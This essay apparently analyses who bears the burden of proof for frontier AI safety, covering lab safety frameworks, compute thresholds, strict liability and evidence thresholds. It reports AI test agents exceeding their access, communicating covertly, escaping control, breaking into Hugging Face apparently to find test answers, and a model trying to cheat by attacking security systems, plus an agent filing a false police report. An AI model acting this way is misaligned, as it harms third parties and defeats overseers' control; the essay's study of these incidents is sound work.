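Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out the need for them. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without those safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic had waited for proof that the model was dangerous, it would have released Opus 4 with the ordinary safeguards.

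The rule worked partly because a false alarm would have done little harm. If Opus 4 was harmless, some biologists had to put up with a filter that refused legitimate questions, and Anthropic could relax the filter later. The same trigger would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, describes a similar practice. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or tools.

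Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals with the same uncertainty by adding an alert threshold below each critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, which gave the company time to test further and prepare safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. That version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

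### When nothing can be ruled out

As models improve, companies will more often be unable to rule out danger. Anthropic (2026) decided on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it met part of the burden without first settling whether the trigger had been reached.

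Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The original had committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. But Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

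Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether Anthropic must delay a model depends on its competitors. The requirement applies only to "highly capable" models, which have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that risk is contained, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. The policy does not require a delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to release will probably be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

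The threshold for automating AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective training scale by nine in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an investor filing in which the company explains that it made the decision "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier and concludes that the model has not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain."

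As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. A forecast is a sensible trigger for safeguards that take months to build, but it leaves unclear when some of the policy's duties begin. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report whose public version omits important information, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold.

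Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company thus held models back even after weakening its formal commitment to do so. Outsiders can rely less on a pause like this than on a rule, because they cannot predict when it will start or what evidence would end it.

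### OpenAI and the critical cyber threshold

The most demanding test so far of the "cannot rule out" rule was Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

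On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out this level. It tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. Astra also did well on that test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

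On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The precautionary rule had brought in stricter controls 25 days earlier. A rule that required proof first would have left a model with critical hacking abilities under weaker controls for those 25 days.

The same post announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. At first, OpenAI gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

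This is strong evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol, but weaker evidence that the remaining risk was small enough, because 8.5% of the forbidden requests still got past the model's refusals and OpenAI had to rely on other layers to stop them. OpenAI itself decided both that the burden had shifted to it and that it had met the burden.

The episode also persuaded OpenAI that its triggers came too late. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority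 alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity, which in effect shifted the burden of persuasion to whoever wanted to continue.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not applied such monitoring to the models that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A trigger based on capability can fail in this way whenever a developer misjudges a model before testing it. This supports OpenAI's later view that every frontier run using reinforcement learning should require safety documentation, whatever the model's measured capabilities. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

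### Is compute a good warning sign?

Critics of legal triggers argue that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later, far below the EU's threshold. The computer scientist Sara Hooker added in 2024 that developers can improve a model after training, for instance by letting it spend more time on each answer. A small model trained on biological data could also be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

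Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds the same year, agreed that compute is a crude measure. They wanted to use it only as a first filter to identify models worth a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training starts. A regulator can apply the threshold without evidence of danger, which avoids the trap in the 1976 American chemicals law.

Using compute as a first filter can make the developer of a large but harmless model do some testing, which is tolerable. It can also miss a small but dangerous model, which is worse because the presumption never applies and the developer never has to rebut it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate smaller models and change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. But the Commission still has to learn about a smaller model before designating it, and a delegated act takes time.

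A general measure of intelligence would not solve this problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November 30 proposal for successive capability thresholds, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, the proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. A threshold with a real duty to prove safety would be a limit, so Downes is too harsh in calling the whole proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But a model's general ability to predict text does not show whether it can attack a power station.

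Compute and capability would work better as triggers for different burdens. Crossing a compute threshold could require a developer to test its model and hand over the results. A worrying result could then require the developer to persuade a regulator that the model is safe. How worrying the result must be is a separate choice that depends partly on how severe the consequences are.

### Staying below the line

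Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model could train it on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, which would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations and avoid the EU presumption. The model would probably be only slightly weaker. Companies respond to thresholds in other areas of law. Many French labor rules start to apply at 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French companies with 49.

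This objection has little force for the leading developers. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, so a company that stayed below that level would fall far behind. The threshold could matter more to developers just behind the frontier. They cannot avoid it by splitting training into stages, because the EU and California both count the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training.

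The public may even want developers to stay below a threshold deliberately, if the threshold reflects how dangerous a model is. Leaving virology papers out of the training data to stay below a biology threshold probably makes a model safer, while removing a fifth of the data at random to stay below a compute threshold mostly makes it a worse model. This is another reason to base the heavier burden on capability, provided that developers do not stay below the threshold simply by testing badly.

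### Rewriting the trigger

The objection that companies can change their own rules is harder to answer. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic still made the standard easier to meet just before it had to comply.

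The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi charges that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic then revised its threshold for automating AI research in April and again in July. The July revision made clear that AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing down would not meet the threshold. Four months later, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold anyway, so it did not use that revision to avoid an unwelcome finding.

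Defenders reply that fixed rules would be worse, because the people who write them know little about future models. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later the company admitted that its methods could not measure such a margin with confidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document," and most of the changes OpenAI made in August 2026 made it stricter. These are good reasons to allow revisions, but not to let a company revise a rule for a model that is about to trigger it.

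The company also controls the people who decide whether a trigger has been reached. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outside assessors could help, but they need to see the evidence. Altman had promised researchers "employee level" access, but the program OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

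California's SB 53 supplies part of the remedy by letting the state enforce a trigger that a company set for itself. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

However, companies can keep their stricter promises out of that framework. OpenAI files its *Frontier Governance Framework* under the California law and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents. A legislature could close this gap by requiring one binding document. It could also let a weaker threshold apply only to models whose training starts after the change, so that a developer could not weaken a threshold for a model after seeing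 its test results.

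## The view that strict liability should replace proof of fault

The first three views differ on who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Some lawyers think a court can avoid much of this dispute when it decides who pays for an accident. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its AI system causes, even if the developer proved that it had been careful.

American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. If a construction company's blasting breaks a neighbor's windows, the neighbor doesn't have to show that the company used too much dynamite.

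Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts or state legislatures should extend this rule to advanced AI, because developers' safeguards are imperfect and some risk remains even if everyone is careful. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what a careful developer would have done based on cutting-edge research. The law professor Gabriel Weil made a more detailed case in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for.

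Economists also favor strict liability because it affects how much of a risky activity a company does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents on the open internet. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each year every agent still does $1,000 of damage to strangers' websites and earns the company only $600. Under negligence law, the company pays for none of the damage and keeps all 1,000 running. Under strict liability, it would lose $400 on each agent and shut them down.

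### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

The doctrine grew out of an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The mill owner had hired reputable contractors and had not been careless himself, but he still had to pay for the damage.

In the US, a judge decides whether an activity qualifies for strict liability, usually with one of two tests from the American Law Institute. Under the older test, from the Second Restatement, the judge weighs six factors: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how severe the harm could be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place is suitable, and whether the dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community. Under the Third Restatement, the judge considers only whether the activity is uncommon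 and whether it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Writing emails with a chatbot would not come close to meeting either test, but testing an agent that can break into well-protected computer systems might. Nobody can say how likely a disaster is, but the harm could be enormous. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that developing and releasing frontier AI could "conceivably" qualify, for example if AI systems became able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, as OpenAI's models since have.

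The hardest question is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. The court reasoned that negligence law was enough because careful maintenance and handling could have prevented the leak.

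Porcaro calls the break-in at Hugging Face a "perfect example" of why AI needs the stricter rule, because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. But a lack of safeguards suggests carelessness. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, blame ordinary operational failures and see no evidence that OpenAI was unable to control its agents. If they are right, the break-in resulted from carelessness, like the leak from the tank car, and does little to show that AI is dangerous even when handled carefully.

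Developers and their critics can both appeal to the factor of common usage. More than a billion people use AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and van der Merwe and colleagues count that small number in favor of strict liability. Developers could answer with the Third Restatement's example of electricity. A single company may run the wires in a town, but the wires reach almost every building, so courts can treat supplying electricity as a common activity.

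The suitability of the place matters for explosives, which are safer in a remote quarry than in a city. The closest equivalent for AI is whether a developer tests an agent on isolated machines or on ones that can reach the internet. The last factor, value to the community, favors developers because models help with medicine, programming and other work. This factor carries less weight if the activity being judged is one dangerous experiment rather than AI development as a whole.

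A judge could reasonably apply strict liability to testing hacking agents on poorly isolated machines, but would probably not apply it to releasing a general chatbot. Even the first ruling is uncertain, because courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. A legislature could add an activity to the list by statute.

### What the injured party still has to prove

Strict liability removes the dispute about care but leaves several others. The injured party must still prove that the activity caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even a victim who does may have to show that the criminal would have failed without the model, in which case the parties would again argue about marginal risk, this time to settle causation.

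The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability, because the danger of blasting comes from flying debris and shock waves, not from frightening animals. Similarly, a developer strictly liable for its AI agents' hacking would not be strictly liable if one of them insulted a customer.

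A defendant can be strictly liable even when a criminal caused the harm. In 1973 thieves blew up an explosives store outside Anchorage to hide an earlier theft, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable. A court could reason the same way if someone stole a dangerous model from its developer.

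The damage requirement is a bigger obstacle for AI. Porcaro admits that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts might extend it, especially if a cyberattack shut down a hospital, but most cyberattacks cause less tangible harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests that led to the July break-in without some of the safeguards it uses in public products. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an OpenAI team noticed on May 26 that agents were leaving messages for each other and getting online without permission, but did not stop the tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff advised that the tests could continue. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

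Another alert on July 5 showed that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. On July 10, agents began breaking into Hugging Face. About 700 took part and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test.

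Hugging Face contacted the FBI and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not confirm until July 20 that its models were responsible. It shut down the research models on July 23 and found one last version still running on July 29. So for several days, neither company knew whom Hugging Face could sue.

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its losses. What it had to prove would depend on the rule.

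| Rule | What Hugging Face must prove | If the evidence about OpenAI's care is balanced | If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI was careless, and this caused damage the law recognizes | Hugging Face loses | Hugging Face loses |
| Presumption of fault | OpenAI's agents caused damage the law recognizes | Hugging Face wins | Hugging Face loses, if OpenAI can prove it |
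| Strict liability | The tests were abnormally dangerous (unless a statute settles this), and they caused damage the rule covers | Hugging Face wins | Hugging Face wins |

Proving carelessness would probably not be Hugging Face's main difficulty, because OpenAI had received several warnings and had restarted the tests three days before the attack. But much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' full records and that OpenAI had not agreed by July 27. A presumption of fault would make OpenAI bear the risk of gaps in those records. In an American lawsuit, Hugging Face could also demand the records from OpenAI before trial.

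Damage would be harder to prove under any of the three rules if Hugging Face's losses were mostly staff time and investigation costs. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim over unwanted emails because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system recover the cost of checking it, but only from someone who knowingly gained access without permission. Strict liability would help a company in Hugging Face's position only if it also covered staff time and investigation costs.

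The choice of rule would have mattered more if OpenAI had shut the tests down at the first alert and the agents had still escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Hugging Face would have suffered the same harm but would have been compensated only under strict liability.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

A favorable burden of proof doesn't help a victim that won't sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime, but rather than rush to court he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defenses. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, read Delangue's remarks as a hint that the company was too small to fight the largest AI companies in court.

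A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29. It argues that OpenAI "knowingly" caused unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems, and it cites a California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. To show its own injury, LASST says the incident diverted dozens of hours of its staff's work. It wants a court order against further hacking, not damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

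California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit on November 16 alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

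Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every user whom OpenAI misled. Either way, the total would depend little on the harm to Hugging Face.

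Both California suits are at an early stage. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and on September 28 its attorney general asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Two days later, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). A Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana have also opened inquiries into the incident.

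Criminal law fits this kind of accident badly. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI's conduct would read like a confession if the reports said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent". But under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thinks a company can claim ignorance only the first time. That is reasonable for later attacks, but knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular company.

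On September 30, several senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when those models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They hope this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by their AI agents. Civil liability could work without proof of fault, but criminal liability would be harder to justify without it because serious crimes normally require proof of a guilty mind.

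Disclosure complements strict liability, because victims cannot sue a company if they do not know it harmed them. In October, the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents and help the affected organizations repair the damage. Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had made the false report to the Philadelphia police and had also tried to fill in visa applications. Anthropic had not told the governments involved until months after the incidents. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes the order as the closest the Trump administration had come to a mandate for AI companies.

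### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A court cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, and its next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The average cost is $2 billion to the public but only $20 million to the developer, which can lose at most $200 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million and halves the risk would save the public $1 billion on average but save the developer only $10 million. A developer that cared only about money would not buy it, even under strict liability.

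Weil proposes charging developers punitive damages after near misses, while they can still pay. In this example, about $1.98 billion of the average cost is damage the developer could never pay for. Suppose the same weakness also has a 2% chance of causing a small accident first, with damage the developer could pay for. If a court then charged the developer $99 billion in punitive damages, the average cost to the developer would be 2% of that, or $1.98 billion. The developer would then have a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

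American law would need major changes to allow an award like this. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court has also ruled that the Constitution will rarely permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the small accident caused $1 million of damage, Weil's award would be 99,000 times as large. A court can consider harm that might have happened, but nobody knows whether that could justify so large an award.

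Punitive damages for near misses would also bring back much of the dispute that strict liability is meant to avoid. To calculate the award, the court would have to decide how likely it was that the small accident would have been a catastrophe. Experts disagree widely about such probabilities, and someone would have to bear the burden of proof. The break-in at Hugging Face was arguably a near miss, but a jury could not tell from the number of datasets the agents reached how close they came to something worse.

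Compulsory insurance would require a developer to buy cover before training or releasing a dangerous model, so the developer would pay for some of the risk even if no accident happened. Victims could collect from the insurer if the developer went bankrupt. Because the insurer would have to pay claims, it would want evidence about the model and could charge less for better safeguards. The developer would then have to persuade an insurer of the model's safety, much as it would have to persuade a regulator under a licensing rule.

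Insurers do not yet know how to price the risk from AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that most of it falls under ordinary policies whose premiums do not account for it, and that insurers are starting to exclude it. Past losses are a poor guide because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Three companies also provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test agents directly, as cyber insurers already test networks, and think billions of dollars of cover could be available by 2030. Several of them work for insurers or insurance brokers and could profit from such a market, though they acknowledge that it has far to go.

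Billions of dollars would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not a catastrophe. For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund shared by frontier developers, bonds that pay out after a disaster, and government support. Similarly, American nuclear operators each buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if one has a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. Their liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. In the $20 trillion example, a fund of that size would cover less than a thousandth of the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should support safety regulation rather than replace it.

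### Open models, small firms and useful work

Critics fear that strict liability would discourage companies from publishing model weights. A developer that publishes the weights can't monitor the model or charge customers for the risk, as it could if it ran the model on its own servers. It could still owe damages years later for something a stranger did with the model.

Supporters can reply that victims already bear this cost. Altman has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, though his company, OpenAI, competes with them. But the public gets many of the benefits of open models for free, including research that their developers never hear about. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but earned little from the benefits might withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

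Existing doctrine could give companies a reason to publish the weights of their most dangerous models. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, courts typically do not apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object after it has left the maker's control. A developer that published its weights could compare itself to a dynamite manufacturer that had sold its dynamite, while one that kept its model on its own servers would still be in control. A statute would have to address this incentive, for example by making a developer liable for harm from published weights only if the model exceeded a set level of dangerous capability.

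Without compulsory insurance, strict liability deters a start-up less than it deters Google, because a start-up with $5 million can lose only $5 million. Large companies might therefore move risky projects into small subsidiaries. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, but it would also effectively ban start-ups if no insurer would cover them. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring insurance only for models with dangerous capabilities, whatever the size of the company, and by letting small developers join a shared fund.

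The broadest objection is that developers would have to pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and would give up valuable work as a result. A developer whose work is worth more than the harm it causes can pay for the harm and still make a profit, provided it earns most of what the work is worth. That is as doubtful for medical research as for open models. Governments could make up the difference with grants or prizes, which would at least avoid making accident victims subsidize the research.

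Kahn also reports a concern that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for a hospital's misuse of its model might prefer to run the medical service itself. Legislatures could avoid this by dividing liability according to who controlled the system. Porcaro suggests instead that the company hosting the model and the customer using it could each owe the full damages. That would help victims, who could collect from whichever one had the money, but the two would still have to argue over blame when dividing the payment.

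## How much evidence should move the burden

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to judge how careful a developer was, but strict liability gives a regulator no basis for deciding whether to allow a release. Any rule that shifts the burden of proof needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, sets that threshold by comparing how harmful the two possible mistakes would be.

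### Weighing two mistakes

Call the cost of wrongly holding back a safe model D, and the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one H. H is a net figure, so it already allows for any good the dangerous model would do. If the probability that a model is dangerous is p, holding it back costs (1 − p) × D on average, because this is a mistake only if the model is safe. Releasing it costs p × H on average. Holding it back is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which simplifies to:

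p > D / (D + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard of "more likely than not." In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Kaplow (2012) criticizes courts and scholars for widely assuming that the mistakes are equally bad without justifying it. The assumption is wrong whenever one mistake is much worse than the other. For example, an examiner should want more assurance about someone who will drive trucks full of hazardous chemicals than about an ordinary driver.

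High stakes alone do not lower the threshold. Kaplow points out that multiplying both losses by the same number does not change the balance. If AI turns out to be ten times as harmful as people expect but also ten times as useful, D and H both grow tenfold and the threshold stays the same. Someone who wants a stricter rule for AI than for other technologies has to argue that the harm from a bad release is large compared with the loss from delay.

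### From a test result to a decision

Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous. A dangerous-capability evaluation flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are safe. The evaluation flags 160 dangerous models and 490 safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 160 in 650, or about 25%. It clears 40 dangerous models and 9,310 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is about 0.4%.

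| Cost of a wrong release compared with a wrong hold | Threshold | Untested model (2%) | Flagged model (25%) | Model with a clean result (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Release | Release | Release |
| 19 times | 5% | Release | Hold | Release |
| 99 times | 1% | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | Hold | Hold | Hold |

When H is 19 times D, an untested model is below the 5% threshold, so the developer may release it unless a test flags it. When H is 99 times D, the same model is above the 1% threshold, so the developer must produce a clean test result before releasing it. Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, because they assign different ratios of H to D.

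Under the ordinary civil standard, shown in the first row, a regulator would have to prove danger on the balance of probabilities, so it could not stop a model with a one in four chance of being dangerous.

The quality of the test matters most when the threshold is low. If the test catches 40% of dangerous models, it clears 120 dangerous models along with the 9,310 safe ones, so a model that passes still has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. That meets a 5% threshold but not a 1% threshold. To get below 1%, the test has to catch at least 53% of dangerous models. A developer that relies on a clean result under a strict rule therefore has to prove that the test works and that the model passed it.

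*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules amount to a minimum strength of evidence, measured by how much more often harmful cases produce that evidence than harmless ones. Dangerous models produce a flag 16 times as often as safe ones (80% against 5%). A second, independent flag would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 25% to about 84%. Clean results also add up, but more slowly. Reaching the 0.01% threshold in the last row would take four independent clean results, and nearly one safe model in five would fail at least one of the four tests. Running the same test four times would not count, because a test that misses a dangerous model once will probably miss it again.

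The starting probability that a model is dangerous matters as much as the test. If only 0.2% of models were dangerous, a flagged model would have just a 3% chance of being dangerous, too low to justify a hold at the 5% threshold. If 10% were dangerous, even the 5% threshold would require a clean result before release. The burden should therefore move to developers as models become more capable, even if nobody changes their mind about the costs. A compute threshold like the EU's picks out models with a higher starting probability, because the largest training runs are the most likely to produce dangerous abilities. Some lawyers dislike using such background rates against an individual. Kaplow replies that when the decision concerns future conduct, ignoring them would be like a doctor reading a test result without asking how common the disease is.

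### Projects that never start

The formula treats the supply of models as fixed, but developers decide what to build partly by predicting what a regulator will allow. Kaplow gives the example of a drug company that may not begin research if it expects approval to be difficult. He would include these effects on developers' decisions in the calculation. A stricter threshold has the benefit of discouraging some harmful projects, but it also discourages some harmless ones.

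Suppose a stricter rule leads developers to abandon 40 models that would otherwise have reached the public, and one of the 40 is dangerous. If H is 19 times D, society avoids a loss of 19D but gives up 39D. If the rule leads developers to abandon only ten models, including the dangerous one, society avoids the same loss and gives up only 9D. A regulator cannot find out which situation it is in by testing finished models, because the answer depends on how developers respond to the rule.

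In a lawsuit after an accident, the evidence threshold matters almost entirely for its effect on behavior, since the court cannot undo the release. Kaplow finds that the best threshold for such cases bears almost no relation to 50%. He considers it plausible, though not certain, that a higher standard of proof would even hurt careful companies. If it weakened deterrence, more accidents would happen, and the authorities would open more investigations and sometimes blame the wrong company.

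### Error rates for new drugs

Drug regulators face the same choice with much better data. In a drug trial, researchers set the highest acceptable chance that an ineffective drug will pass, usually 2.5%. (The share of approved drugs that are ineffective is a different number, because it also depends on how many ineffective drugs companies test.)

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used American data on the harm each disease does to calculate the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug. They defined the best limit as the one that minimizes the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. Most of these patients will die without a new treatment, so missing an effective drug harms them far more than trying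 an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than current practice.

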